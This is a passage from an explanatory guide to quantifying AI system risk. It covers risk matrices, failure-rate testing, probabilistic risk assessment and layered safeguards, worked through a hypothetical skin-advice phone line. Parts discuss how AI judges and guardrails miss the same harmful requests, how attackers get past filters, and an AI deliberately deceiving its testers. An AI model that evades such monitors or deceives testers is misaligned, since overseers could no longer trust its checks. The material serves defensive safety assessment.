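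A lookup table is a sound tool because people can discuss each cell and decide what should happen there. Averaging or adding the codes produces misleading results. The Risk Priority Number in FMEA has a similar fault because it multiplies the ratings. If the detection ratings are equal, a severity of 9 with an occurrence of 4 gets the same score as a severity of 4 with an occurrence of 9, so a rare death can rank the same as a common nuisance.

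### How a risk matrix can mislead

Engineers call a table like this a risk matrix. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can give two very different risks the same rating, or even rate the smaller risk higher. He also found that when severe harms are rare and mild harms are common, as they often are, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

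The Codex table can make this mistake with two hazards on the skin-advice line (all figures are illustrative).

| Hazard | Chance in a year | Deaths if it happens | Code | Decision | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phone system drops an emergency transfer | 0.2% | 1 | 1C | Stop | 0.002 |
| A faulty update goes unnoticed for three months | 0.09% | 40 | 1D | Senior decision | 0.036 |

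The update has 18 times the expected deaths of the dropped transfer, but only the dropped transfer forces the service to stop. The table misranks them because category 1 has no upper limit and the update's likelihood falls just below the line between occasional and remote.

Narrower categories would make such reversals smaller but wouldn't prevent them. A service that has the underlying numbers should therefore compare them directly and use the codes only to decide who has to approve what.

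Nancy Leveson's *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019) proposes using STPA to inform the ratings. This would help the health service, because an STPA scenario describes what has to go wrong before anyone comes to harm. An assessor can then estimate how likely each of those failures is, which is easier than judging "death from a mix-up of two moles" as a whole.

A matrix also rates each hazard separately, so it can hide their combined risk. If a log contains 30 independent hazards and each has a 3% chance of causing harm in a year, the chance that at least one causes harm that year is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%.

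### The missing half of the method

Khlaaf's paper explains how to find hazards, record them and assign them codes, but explicitly leaves out how to estimate likelihood. This is a large gap, because half of every code depends on likelihood. Khlaaf thinks filling it will take new techniques from fields as different as machine learning and social science.

Engineers normally rely on measured failure rates for hardware. For software, they follow stricter development and checking practices to reach a higher Safety Integrity Level, which corresponds to a target probability that a safety function fails when needed. Khlaaf argues that neither approach carries over to AI models. Many checking techniques, such as mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, don't yet work on them. The people who design a model decide how it learns but not what it learns, so even an excellent development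 process is weak evidence of how the model will behave.

Each method below supplies a different part of the missing estimate, so the health service will need more than one.

### What a clean test can establish

The simplest way to estimate likelihood is to count failures in a test. Claiming with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p requires about 3/p trials with no failures, which follows from the 3/n limit used in the test for H2.

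| Claimed failure rate | Clean calls required | Time for the skin-advice line to handle as many |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 8 days |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 12 weeks |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | More than 2 years |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | More than 220 years |

A nurse would need 500,000 hours to listen to three million ten-minute calls, so testing alone can't support a rating of "improbable" for a single call on this service. If one test call fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of calls tested, and supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 calls rather than 3,000.

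The better evidence for very low rates comes from what a system can't do. A system with no connection to the appointment calendar can't cancel an appointment, and showing this doesn't require testing three million calls. The "improbable" rating for weapons-building with Codex rested on the same kind of argument, which holds only until someone adds a new tool or a stronger model.

This kind of statistics can still be used despite Khlaaf's objection that software doesn't fail at random, because the randomness comes from the callers. Even if the system always gave the same answer to the same call, the service couldn't predict which calls it would receive, and a random sample of calls would still show how often the answer was wrong. The result applies to the version the service tested and to callers like those in the sample.

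A failure rate measured on random inputs greatly understates the risk from attackers, who choose their inputs. Suppose one photograph in a million contains a pattern that makes the model give the wrong answer. Ordinary users will almost never send one, but someone who has discovered the pattern can send it every time. For hazards that depend on malice, assessors should instead consider how much effort an attack takes and who would want to carry it out.

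### Weighting by use

A test can also mislead when its mix of cases differs from the mix that the system meets in use. To correct for this, assessors divide the cases into groups, measure the failure rate in each and weight it by the group's share of real use:

P = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + s_k f_k

Here *s* is a group's share of use, *f* is its failure rate and *k* is the number of groups. Suppose the skin-advice line gives wrong advice in 2% of calls from people with lighter skin, who make up 90% of callers, and in 12% of calls from people with darker skin.

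| Callers | Share of calls | Failure rate | Wrong answers in 13,400 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 90% | 2% | 241 |
| Darker skin | 10% | 12% | 161 |
| Everyone | 100% | 3% | 402 |

The overall error rate of 3% is correct, but callers with darker skin get wrong answers six times as often as other callers. They make up a tenth of callers and get 40% of the wrong answers. If the service expanded into a city where 40% of callers had darker skin, the overall rate would double to 6% without any change to the model.

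The overall rate can also lead to the wrong decision. If the harm were major (category 3), a failure rate of 3% per call would give 3B, which senior managers are allowed to accept. The rate for callers with darker skin would give 3A, which nobody is allowed to accept. Khlaaf and colleagues considered how harm was distributed when they rated the Codex hazards, but a code such as 3B doesn't show this. The service should rate each group separately and record the worst rating in the log.

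It also has to test enough people in the smaller group. With only 30 darker-skinned volunteers and a true failure rate of 12%, it would have an 11% chance of seeing one failure or none, and could easily conclude that nothing was wrong. It makes more sense to recruit equal numbers from each group, measure the two rates, and apply the weights afterwards.

A difference in performance between skin tones is a realistic worry. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) tested three image classifiers on 656 photographs of skin conditions with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. Both the classifiers and dermatologists did worse on dark skin. Further training on this diverse set closed the classifiers' gap between light and dark skin.

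AI assistance can also widen gaps in how accurately doctors diagnose different groups of patients. In *Deep Learning-Aided Decision Support for Diagnosis of Skin Disease Across Skin Tones* (2024), Groh, Badri and colleagues asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. Suggestions from an AI system made both groups more accurate overall but widened this gap for the primary-care doctors, even though the researchers had designed the system to perform equally well across skin tones.

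These studies concern systems that only classify pictures. A general-purpose multimodal model also processes the caller's spoken history, which could compensate for a poor reading of the photograph. It could also increase the errors if the model misinterprets the accents of the same callers whose skin it assesses poorly. The service therefore has to measure failure rates for skin tone and accent together, and can't rely on results from an older picture classifier instead.

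### From a test rate to a number of harmful images

The weighting formula also shows that a forecast can be far off if it applies the 1.09% from OpenAI's adversarial test of Sunburst to ordinary use. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported that people were creating more than 3 billion images a week when that model came out. Multiplying 3 billion by 1.09% gives 32.7 million unsafe images a week, but this assumes that every user is trying to get one.

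If *q* is the share of users' requests that seek forbidden images, those requests produce about 3 billion × *q* × 1.09% unsafe images a week. OpenAI hasn't published *q*, which almost entirely determines the answer.

| Share of requests that seek forbidden images (illustrative) | Unsafe images a week |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,270 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 32,700 |
| 1 in 100 | 327,000 |
| All of them | 32.7 million |

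Even these figures leave out innocent requests that produce unsafe images. The test didn't measure how often this happens, but a rate of one in a million would add about 3,000 unsafe images a week, nearly doubling the total in the first row.

The 1.09% rate may also be wrong for real misuse. OpenAI wrote its prompts to be challenging, and many people who want a forbidden image will ask for it clumsily, which should make them easier to stop. Others will keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, a person who made 50 attempts would have a 42% chance of getting at least one unsafe image. For the schoolteacher whose pupil wants a humiliating picture, the chance of success over repeated attempts matters more than the rate per prompt.

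The same caution applies to text models. OpenAI built a safety test for GPT-5.5 Instant around difficult cases, as it did for GPT-Live, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. These rates are useful for comparing versions, but to estimate likelihood, an assessor also has to find out how often the difficult cases occur.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Some harms are too rare or too new to count. Engineers in the nuclear industry estimate the chance of a damaged reactor core by breaking the accident into a sequence of events and estimating each one. They call this probabilistic risk assessment. Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, have adapted it for AI. An assessor who follows their method works like this:

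1. Record the system's version, the assumptions about it and the period that the estimates will cover, such as one year.
2. Go through the system's capabilities, its knowledge of risky subjects, the tools and surroundings that let it act, and the parts of life it could affect. For each one, ask what harm would become possible if it were as strong as it plausibly could be while the others stayed the same.
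3. Write each scenario as a chain of causes, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. Consider both harms from doing something too well and harms from doing it badly.
4. Choose a severity level from 1 to 6.
5. Estimate the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. Combine them and choose a likelihood level from 0 to 8, where most levels cover a tenfold range.
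6. Record the evidence, the assumptions and how much the answer would change if an assumption were wrong.
7. Look up the risk level, from 0 to 9, in a table of severity and likelihood.
8. If several people are assessing the system, have them make their estimates separately, compare their reasons where they disagree, and keep the highest estimate that remains after the discussion.

Assessors can use evidence from other tests at the fifth step. For instance, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessor would first check how closely the test resembled the scenario, then treat the result as partial evidence for the scenario's step "someone gets past the filter".

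Hazard H2, in which the system combines a photograph of one mole with the history of another, shows how the estimate works. The figures are illustrative.

| Step | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The caller photographs one mole and describes another | 1% | Nurses' experience |
| The system doesn't notice | 1% | Upper limit from 300 clean test calls |
| The caller has a dangerous mole, and the mix-up hides it | 5% | Clinic records |
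| The caller stays at home and dies as a result | 40% | Dermatologists' judgement |

The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.4, or two deaths per million calls. Over 13,400 calls, this gives about a 2.7% chance of a death in a year. H2 is therefore rated 1B in the Codex table, which is in the "unacceptable" category. In Wisakanto and colleagues' table it gets a risk level of 4 out of 9, because a single death is at the bottom of their severity scale.

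The condition "given that the earlier steps have happened" can change the estimate substantially. Older callers with poor eyesight may be more likely both to confuse two moles and to have a melanoma. If the third probability is 5% for callers in general but 15% for those who confuse their moles, using the general figure would understate the risk by a factor of three.

The method's main advantage is that critics can challenge a single step. A dermatologist who thinks 40% is too high can propose a lower figure, and everyone can see how much the answer changes. The table also shows where more work would help. The 1% in the second row is only the highest rate the test couldn't rule out, so more test calls could lower the estimate, but nobody can do much about how many callers have two moles.

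Its last step is a lookup, so Cox's criticism applies here as well. A 2% chance of 30 deaths gets a risk level of 5, while a 0.09% chance of 30,000 deaths gets a 4, even though the expected number of deaths is 45 times higher. The summary reports the highest level found in each area and doesn't add scenarios together, so ten separate risks at level 4 look the same as one. The likelihood scale also has no level for anything between one in 100 million and one in a trillion.

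Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on expert judgement, may not be fully reproducible, and are hard to check for events that have never happened. The method's accompanying spreadsheet was an alpha version in its first user tests when they published the paper. They report favourable comments from experienced risk assessors, but these comments don't show that the estimates are accurate.

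### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Counting failures ignores near misses. Two models may both pass 1,000 test questions, even though one came close to a dangerous answer several times and the other never did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test.

A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so the same question can get a safe answer on one occasion and a dangerous one on another. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a question produces the dangerous behaviour its elicitation probability. If *n* questions have elicitation probabilities p₁ to p_n, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is:

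1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n)

A few unusually risky questions dominate this result. The forecast therefore concentrates on the highest elicitation probability in the sample, and on how it grows as the sample gets larger:

1. Take a sample of questions like those that users will ask.
2. Estimate each question's elicitation probability. For a particular dangerous text, researchers can calculate this from the probabilities that the model gives to each word. For a broader behaviour, they ask the same question many times.
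3. Plot how the highest probabilities change with the number of questions.
4. Extend the pattern to the number of questions expected in real use.

The logarithm of −log p, where p is the highest elicitation probability among the questions, falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of questions rises. Each tenfold increase in questions therefore shrinks the exponent of p by about the same proportion. For example, if the riskiest of 100 questions had an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁹ and the riskiest of 1,000 had one of 10⁻⁶, the exponent would have shrunk by a third.

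| Questions | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁹ | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | Test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | About 1.7% | Forecast |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no dangerous answers. Among a million questions, there would probably be at least one that got a dangerous answer about once in every 60 times it was asked.

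Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast several kinds of bad model behaviour this way, including helping to make dangerous chemicals and trying to gain power, for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. This improves on the 3/n limit, which is the same whether a model nearly failed or never came close.

The forecast still depends on the pattern continuing and on future questions resembling the sample. It would miss a new trick that spreads on social media the week after release. The calculation from word probabilities also requires access that a model's maker has but customers often lack.

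The health service can apply the easier half of the idea by replaying recordings of its 300 test calls. If one of these calls produces wrong advice 5% of the time, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the problem, while 100 runs would almost certainly reveal it. The extra runs take little effort because no volunteer has to ring again. But they add no new callers, so the service can't count 300 calls replayed 100 times as 30,000 independent calls.

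### Whether a rough number is better than none

Some people would rather not put numbers on severity or likelihood. A figure such as 2.7% looks like a measurement, and a manager who sees it on a slide won't know that one of its four parts came from nurses' memories. Khlaaf criticises security teams' threat-ranking scores as subjective, and warns that using the language of safety engineering without its rigour can give people false assurance. An organisation under pressure to release a product could also adjust a few guesses until the result was acceptable.

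Wisakanto and colleagues reply that people make decisions about these risks anyway. They argue that an estimate within a tenfold range, with its reasons written down, is a better basis for a decision than an unexamined intuition or a vague statement that something is "plausible". They add that a rough estimate can be enough when the possible harm is enormous, because even a probability well below 1% would then justify action.

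Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, take a position between these two. They compare an assessor to a doctor, who asks how a patient feels, orders blood tests, and uses the results of each to decide what to check next. Descriptions can reveal problems that no existing test covers, while measurements are narrower but allow comparisons. They also want a risk measure to give the same result whoever takes it, and to improve when the system improves. The HRI does badly on the last requirement, because a failure that a service reduced from one in 1,100 to one in 900,000 would still be rated "remote".

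Wisakanto and colleagues have the better argument for hazards like those on the skin-advice line. An assessor who writes "remote" has already claimed that the probability is below one in 1,000. Leaving out the number makes that claim harder to check without making it more modest. Giving a number does risk false precision, but the service can reduce that risk by recording a range and the weakest piece of evidence beside every estimate.

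Numerical estimates of likelihood are harder to justify for harms with no precedent, such as those from an AI that deliberately deceives its testers. Experts' estimates of such a risk could differ by a factor of a million, with no test to show whose is closer. Multiplying such a guess by millions of deaths gives a result that depends almost entirely on the guess. It is more honest to leave the likelihood blank, rank the hazard by its severity, and ask what evidence would rule it out.

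The health service could record its two hazards like this (illustrative figures).

| | H1: a caller can't see the mole they have to watch | H2: the system combines two moles |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 1, one death | 1, one death |
| Best estimate | 8% a year | 2.7% a year |
| Plausible range | 1% to 40% | 0.3% to 27% |
| Weakest evidence | How many callers have nobody to check the mole | How often callers confuse two moles |
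| Code | 1B | 1B |
| Codes within the range | 1A, 1B | 1A, 1B, 1C |

The ranges are wide, but for now this doesn't matter because every code within them leads to the same decision, which is to stop. The service would gain nothing by spending another three months refining the estimates before it starts on mitigations. If a range ran from 1C to 1D, the service would have to act on 1C or collect more evidence. The service should also give both hazards equal priority, because the ranges are too wide to tell whether the hazard estimated at 8% is worse than the one estimated at 2.7%.

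## Setting mitigations and checking that they work

Both hazards in the skin-advice log are rated 1B, so the health service can't open the line until it changes something. It could redesign the call, add an automatic check, ask nurses to review the answers or print a warning. Some of these measures would help much more than others, and some would fail on the calls they are meant to catch.

### Writing a requirement that someone can test

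Khlaaf turns the actions needed for mitigations into safety requirements. For example, Khlaaf's lane-change rule for self-driving cars specifies an action, the circumstances and a measurable limit. "The car must change lanes considerately" would address the same hazard, but nobody could test it. Khlaaf's limit of two metres per second squared allows only gentle braking, since a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would take about seven seconds to stop at that rate.

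The wording also protects only road users travelling at a legal speed, so the car could cut in front of a speeding motorcyclist without breaking the rule. Another requirement has to cover speeding traffic.

The health service can write its own requirements in the same way:

1. Turn the hazard round to state what must not happen.
2. Say when the requirement applies.
3. Replace words such as "clearly" or "promptly" with something a tester can observe.
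4. Write down the test and the pass mark before running it.

For H1, where a caller has to watch a mole they can't see, this gives the requirement "The system must not tell a caller to watch a lesion unless the caller can see all of it without help." To test this requirement, volunteers could mark their mole on a paper outline of the body, note whether they can see the mole, and then ring the line.

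### What to try first

MIL-STD-882E ranks mitigations from most to least effective. The order below follows the 2012 text, which the Department of Defense amended in 2023 (*Standard Practice System Safety*).

| Order | Type of measure | Example for H1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a design that eliminates the hazard | Give an appointment to everyone who can't see their lesion |
| 2 | Change the design to lower severity or likelihood | Check these callers at a clinic after three months |
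| 3 | Add a feature or device that interrupts the accident | Software refers the caller if no new photo arrives within a month |
| 4 | Add a warning device | An alert tells a nurse that such a caller is watching a mole |
| 5 | Rely on signs, procedures, training or protective equipment | The system advises the caller to ask a friend to look |

The Department of Defense advises against using warnings and training alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. It reserves likelihood level F, "eliminated", for hazards that are no longer present, and no amount of warning or training can justify that level.

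Many AI products rely heavily on the measures at the bottom of this list. A line under the chat box saying that AI can make mistakes serves as a warning sign. Hong and colleagues treat a language model as an unreliable component that may not follow its instructions, so a written instruction never to reassure certain callers is closer to a procedure than to an engineered device.

Removing a hazard by design can also be simpler than guarding against it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own isolated track, so that it doesn't need sophisticated AI to recognise other traffic.

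Khlaaf and colleagues recommend using the ALARP principle to decide how much mitigation is enough. Under this principle, the residual risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", and assessors weigh the safety a measure would bring against its cost. The principle doesn't set a cost limit, so managers have to choose one and record it. Some ratings in the Codex table, such as 1B, are unacceptable whatever the remedy costs.

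### Rating again

After each set of mitigations, the assessor rates the hazard again and repeats the process if the risk is still too high. The Codex log includes ratings for three hazards before and after mitigation.

| Hazard | Before | Controls | After | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile groups build weapons or other safety-critical systems | 1E | Limits on the number of requests and on generating helper functions | 3E | Review, before and after |
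| Codex writes code that treats some groups unfairly | 2B | Usage policies, blocked outputs, documentation, better-chosen data | 2C | From "stop" to "senior decision" |
| Buggy code from a programmer leads to more buggy code | 2B | Code-analysis tools, further training, documentation | 2C | From "stop" to "senior decision" |

Four kinds of control moved the unfairness hazard by only one level, to 2C, which is still "undesirable". In the later paper, Khlaaf tells assessors to repeat the loop until they have eliminated all undesirable risk, so by that rule the Codex team would have needed another round.

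The weapons hazard fell by two severity categories, but the decision didn't change. The new rating is also hard to justify, because limiting requests might make it rarer for someone to build a weapon with Codex but wouldn't make the weapon less deadly. The log shows a lower severity and the same likelihood, when the opposite would make more sense. An assessor can avoid this by writing beside each mitigation whether it changes severity or likelihood, and how.

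Khlaaf and colleagues call the size of these reductions "still an open question", so the ratings in the "after" column are expectations to be tested. Their log has a column listing ways to verify each control, including red teaming and repeated evaluation of the model.

The Department of Defense requires checks that a measure is in place (verification) and that it works (validation). On the skin-advice line, an engineer can verify that the upload page measures blur in every photograph. To validate the measure, the engineer would have to show that the photographs the page rejects are the ones likely to produce wrong advice.

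Measures can also fail because of how people use them. Hong and colleagues planned a dashboard to monitor their hiking assistant. When they analysed the dashboard itself, they realised that nobody was required to look at it. Anyone who did might also stop after too many alerts. The requirement should therefore name who checks the dashboard, how often, and what that person does next.

### The layers around an image generator

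Developers often combine several mitigations in the hope that one will catch what another misses. In the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI describes these layers:

1. A language model checks the request against OpenAI's policies before the image model receives it.
2. A safety model checks the text and any uploaded pictures, and can stop the process.
3. The same safety model checks the finished image before the user sees it.
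4. For biological misuse, automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns over time, and OpenAI suspends some accounts.
5. Each image carries provenance marks. These are C2PA metadata, which records where the file came from, and SynthID, an invisible watermark.

Only the first three can keep a harmful image from reaching the user. Account review happens afterwards and mainly prevents repeat misuse. Provenance marks could help a schoolteacher prove that a humiliating picture is fake, but they don't prevent misuse.

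The same model does both the input and output checks, which could matter a great deal. The output check can still catch things the input check missed, because the finished image gives the model new evidence. But if the model doesn't recognize a certain gesture as an insult in Brazil, it may pass both the request and the image.

### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose two checks each miss 5% of harmful images. If their mistakes are independent, 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of harmful images get past both. If they miss the same images, 5% get past both and the second check adds nothing.

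Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two checks that see the same input:

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical failures. With two miss rates of 5%, the results are:

| Correlation | Harmful images that both checks miss |
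|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% |
| 0.43 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the number of harmful images that get through. Bloomfield and Rushby call the multiplication argument "simplistic" because some situations are hard for every component and nobody can feasibly prove that failures are independent. They still favour layers. A nuclear plant has a control system, a second system that keeps it within safe limits, and an emergency shutdown. Only the shutdown has to guarantee safety, but the second system almost certainly reduces how often the plant needs it.

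### How often safeguards fail together

The clearest measurements come from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which studied checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. One check was a list of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. Yang gave them 560 actions that they were supposed to block.

| Pair | Missed separately | Expected together if independent | Missed together |
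|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| The rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge caught only about half of what the first had missed, while the crude list of rules caught nearly nine-tenths. Using a judge from another company made little difference. The correlation of 0.43 in the earlier table is the median for Yang's pairs of judges when an action sent to a person is counted as a miss.

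Rules still aren't a good safeguard on their own. They missed 52.9% on actions from fields they weren't written for, such as cloud computing. Yang found no connection between the rules and the judges, but couldn't establish that they were independent. The actions were text and nobody was adapting attacks to the checks, so the figures don't carry over directly to photographs or speech.

Other studies suggest that better models won't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Using a different type of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two types were wrong in the same places, so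 passing cases from one to the other gained little.

Shared errors are also easy to overlook, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains. When two checkers agree, nothing gets flagged, and their agreement looks the same whether both are right or both are wrong.

Deliberate attacks make the problem worse. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around one language model and attacked them. The safeguards often failed on the same requests, and much of this overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier to get through than others, whatever the safeguard. Combining separate measurements of the safeguards made them look safer together than they were, wherever the comparison was precise enough to judge. The strongest safeguard let through 3% of one kind of attack and 19% of another.

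A developer should therefore test the whole stack together, as OpenAI did with its images, and then switch off one layer at a time to see what each contributes. The contribution can be small. When Yang's rule list was tested alone, an extra set of rules cut its misses by a fifth, but those extra rules caught nothing that a group of three AI judges had missed. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), the share of refusals credited to a guardrail that it actually caused ranged from none to nearly all.

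### What extra checks cost legitimate users

Each new layer can also block legitimate requests. If two checks each independently block 5% of them, together they block nearly 10%, and five block about 23%.

Calculation can also be too optimistic about how often safeguards refuse harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed's separate measurements of the seven safeguards implied that together they would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but they refused 83%. The test included harmless counterparts to harmful requests, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. OpenAI's image card doesn't give a rate for wrongly refused requests.

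*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models and found that they balanced missed harm against needless refusal very differently. One of the more balanced, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. If the skin-advice line screened its 13,400 calls a year for emergencies with the same accuracy, it would catch about 12 of 13 emergencies and interrupt about 1,220 other callers, assuming for illustration that one call in a thousand is an emergency.

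That is about a hundred needless interruptions for each emergency. This may be acceptable if an interruption is a short conversation with a nurse, but not if it ends the call. Requirements for a check should therefore limit both kinds of mistake and specify what happens to the people it stops.

### Narrowing and enforcing the operating conditions

Narrowing the ODD can remove a hazard, so that other safeguards don't have to catch it. The health service could restrict the line to its own registered patients, take away a tool or accept fewer kinds of input. By the earlier count, dropping video from a model that takes in text, images, sound and video cuts its input-output routes from 105 to 49. New kinds of input deserve particular caution because, as *0%, 45%, or 99%* observes, they lack the protection that older ones have gained over time.

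A limit only helps if the system stays within it. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guards made of conventional software from guards that depend on AI. For example, conventional navigation software can check whether an AI-controlled aircraft is inside its permitted airspace, and conventional guidance software can bring it back if it leaves. The skin-advice line's timer, tool permissions and list of approved answers also rely on conventional software, but its emergency screening depends on AI.

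Detectors for unusual input can respond to differences unrelated to harm. One detector that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, which read the model's internal activity, was better at telling two sets of harmless prompts apart than at recognising harm. They also set several safeguards to block 1% of one harmless collection, but the same settings did not produce that rate on others. Similarly, a blur detector tuned on photographs from staff members' new phones could reject far too many from callers with old ones.

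The service should test each detector with both permitted and prohibited inputs. For the photograph check, the prohibited inputs could include rashes, tattoos and children's skin, and the permitted ones could include permitted lesions on every skin tone, photographed with many different phones. For each group of callers, the service should report how often each detector misses prohibited inputs and how often it flags permitted ones.

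Yang's results also suggest a better design for emergency screening:

1. At the start of the call, the caller presses a key if they have heavy bleeding, trouble breathing or chest pain. This doesn't require AI.
2. A list of phrases scans the transcript throughout the call.
3. An AI model listens to the original audio. If it read the transcript instead, one mishearing could defeat both checks.
4. If any of these raises an alarm, the caller hears the emergency number and a nurse joins.

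The age check can't be nearly as strong, because a teenager can enter a false year of birth. The service could repeat the age limit in a text message after the call, but that would only be a warning. The service should assume that some children will call, and include such calls in its tests.

### Handing over to a person

A transfer reduces risk only if somebody answers. In Yang's study, one AI judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer. The judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if those 47 counted as caught, but 9.8% if nobody was there to review them. Counting referrals as caught reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that referred more cases. The health service should therefore count a transfer as successful only when a nurse speaks to the caller within a set time, such as two minutes.

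Reviewing the system's answers is a different job from taking over a call. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people tend either to ignore automation or to trust it completely, as the operator of the Uber test car arguably did. People can also misread accurate information. When an engine failed on a British Midland flight in 1989, the pilots shut down the other one, partly because smoke in the cabin would have pointed to that engine on the older aircraft they knew. Several instruments showed which engine was faulty, but the pilots didn't change their minds, and 47 people died.

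These are reasons for caution, not measurements, so a service can't use them to estimate its own detection rate. In the earlier dermatology study, doctors and AI did better together overall, but the primary-care doctors' judgement didn't correct the unfairness between skin tones.

The health service can measure its own reviewers instead. Suppose 60% of its 13,400 calls end in "no appointment unless something changes", and 1% of those answers are wrong. A nurse who reviews all 8,040 answers will see about 99 correct ones for every mistake, which makes it hard to stay alert. Reviewing them at three minutes each takes about 400 hours a year.

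The service could test the nurse's review by secretly adding 50 wrong answers to the queue. If the nurse catches 35, the detection rate is about 70%, with a plausible range of 56% to 81%. At that rate, review would reduce wrong answers from about 80 a year to 24, a useful reduction but much smaller than a manager might assume from "a nurse checks every answer". The nurse should also record a judgement before seeing the system's advice, to reduce the temptation to agree with it.

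### The finished log for the skin-advice line

Both hazards could cause death, so none of the mitigations here changes the severity. A rating of 1C still means "stop", so the service has to bring the likelihood of each hazard under 0.1% a year to get below it. The figures that follow are all illustrative.

For H1, the service first tries advising callers to ask a friend to look. It guesses that this lowers the yearly chance of a death from 8% to 5%, so the rating stays at 1B.

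It then changes the design so that the system asks whether the caller can see the whole lesion clearly without help. If not, ordinary software removes "no appointment" from the approved answers for that call. The hazard remains only for callers the question fails to identify. There are no such failures in 300 short test calls, but the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would put the top of H1's range at about 0.5% a year. After 2,000 calls without a failure, the possible failure rate falls to 0.15% and H1's whole range is below 0.1% a year.

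H2, in which the system combines one mole's appearance with another's history, is harder to fix. Two plausible measures fail:

- The system could judge the photograph and the history separately and follow the more worrying result. But in the forearm example, the photographed mole looks harmless and the history is harmless too, because they belong to different moles.
- A nurse could review the call. But a nurse who receives the same photograph and recording has no way to know that they don't match.

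The service instead asks about every mole on that part of the body and requires a wider photograph of the area. The caller no longer has to distinguish between two moles, because a change in either one leads to an appointment.

Suppose this mitigation fails to reveal the danger in 2% of mix-ups overall, but in 10% of those by callers with poor eyesight. Multiplying H2's original 2.7% by 2% gives about 0.05% a year, or 1D. But if most callers who confuse their moles have poor eyesight, the result is closer to 0.27%, or 1C. The requirement for H1 already gives an appointment to callers who can't see their lesion clearly, so the lower failure rate applies to the rest.

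The weakest part of the estimate is still the nurses' guess that 1% of callers confuse two moles. The service watches 1,000 volunteers make ordinary calls and sees five mix-ups, which halves the estimate and narrows its range.

| | H1: a caller can't see the mole they have to watch | H2: the system combines two moles |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 1B, 8% a year | 1B, 2.7% a year |
| Safety requirement | The system must not give "no appointment" unless the caller can see the whole lesion without help | The system must not give "no appointment" if the caller reports a change in any mole on that part of the body, or if the wider photo shows another lesion that needs a doctor |
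| Evidence | 2,000 short calls with no failures | 1,000 observed calls, and tests with deliberate mix-ups |
| New estimate | 0.01% a year | 0.03% a year |
| Plausible range | 0.002% to 0.08% | 0.01% to 0.08% |
| New rating | 1D | 1D |
| Decision | Senior managers | Senior managers |
| Extra appointments a year | About 1,200 | About 340 |

The service could remove the remaining risk from H1 and H2 by giving everyone an appointment. At $100 each, the other 6,500 or so appointments would cost about $650,000 a year. They would prevent about 0.0004 deaths a year from these two hazards, or one death for every $1.6 billion spent. The appointments would also catch other mistakes, but the measure isn't reasonably practicable for these two hazards alone.

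The 1,540 extra appointments also create a new hazard. If they fill the clinic, a caller with a fast-growing melanoma may wait longer for a doctor. The service adds this to the log as H3, reserves appointments for urgent cases, and starts the loop again for callers who need only a routine appointment.

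## Deciding on release and repeating the assessment

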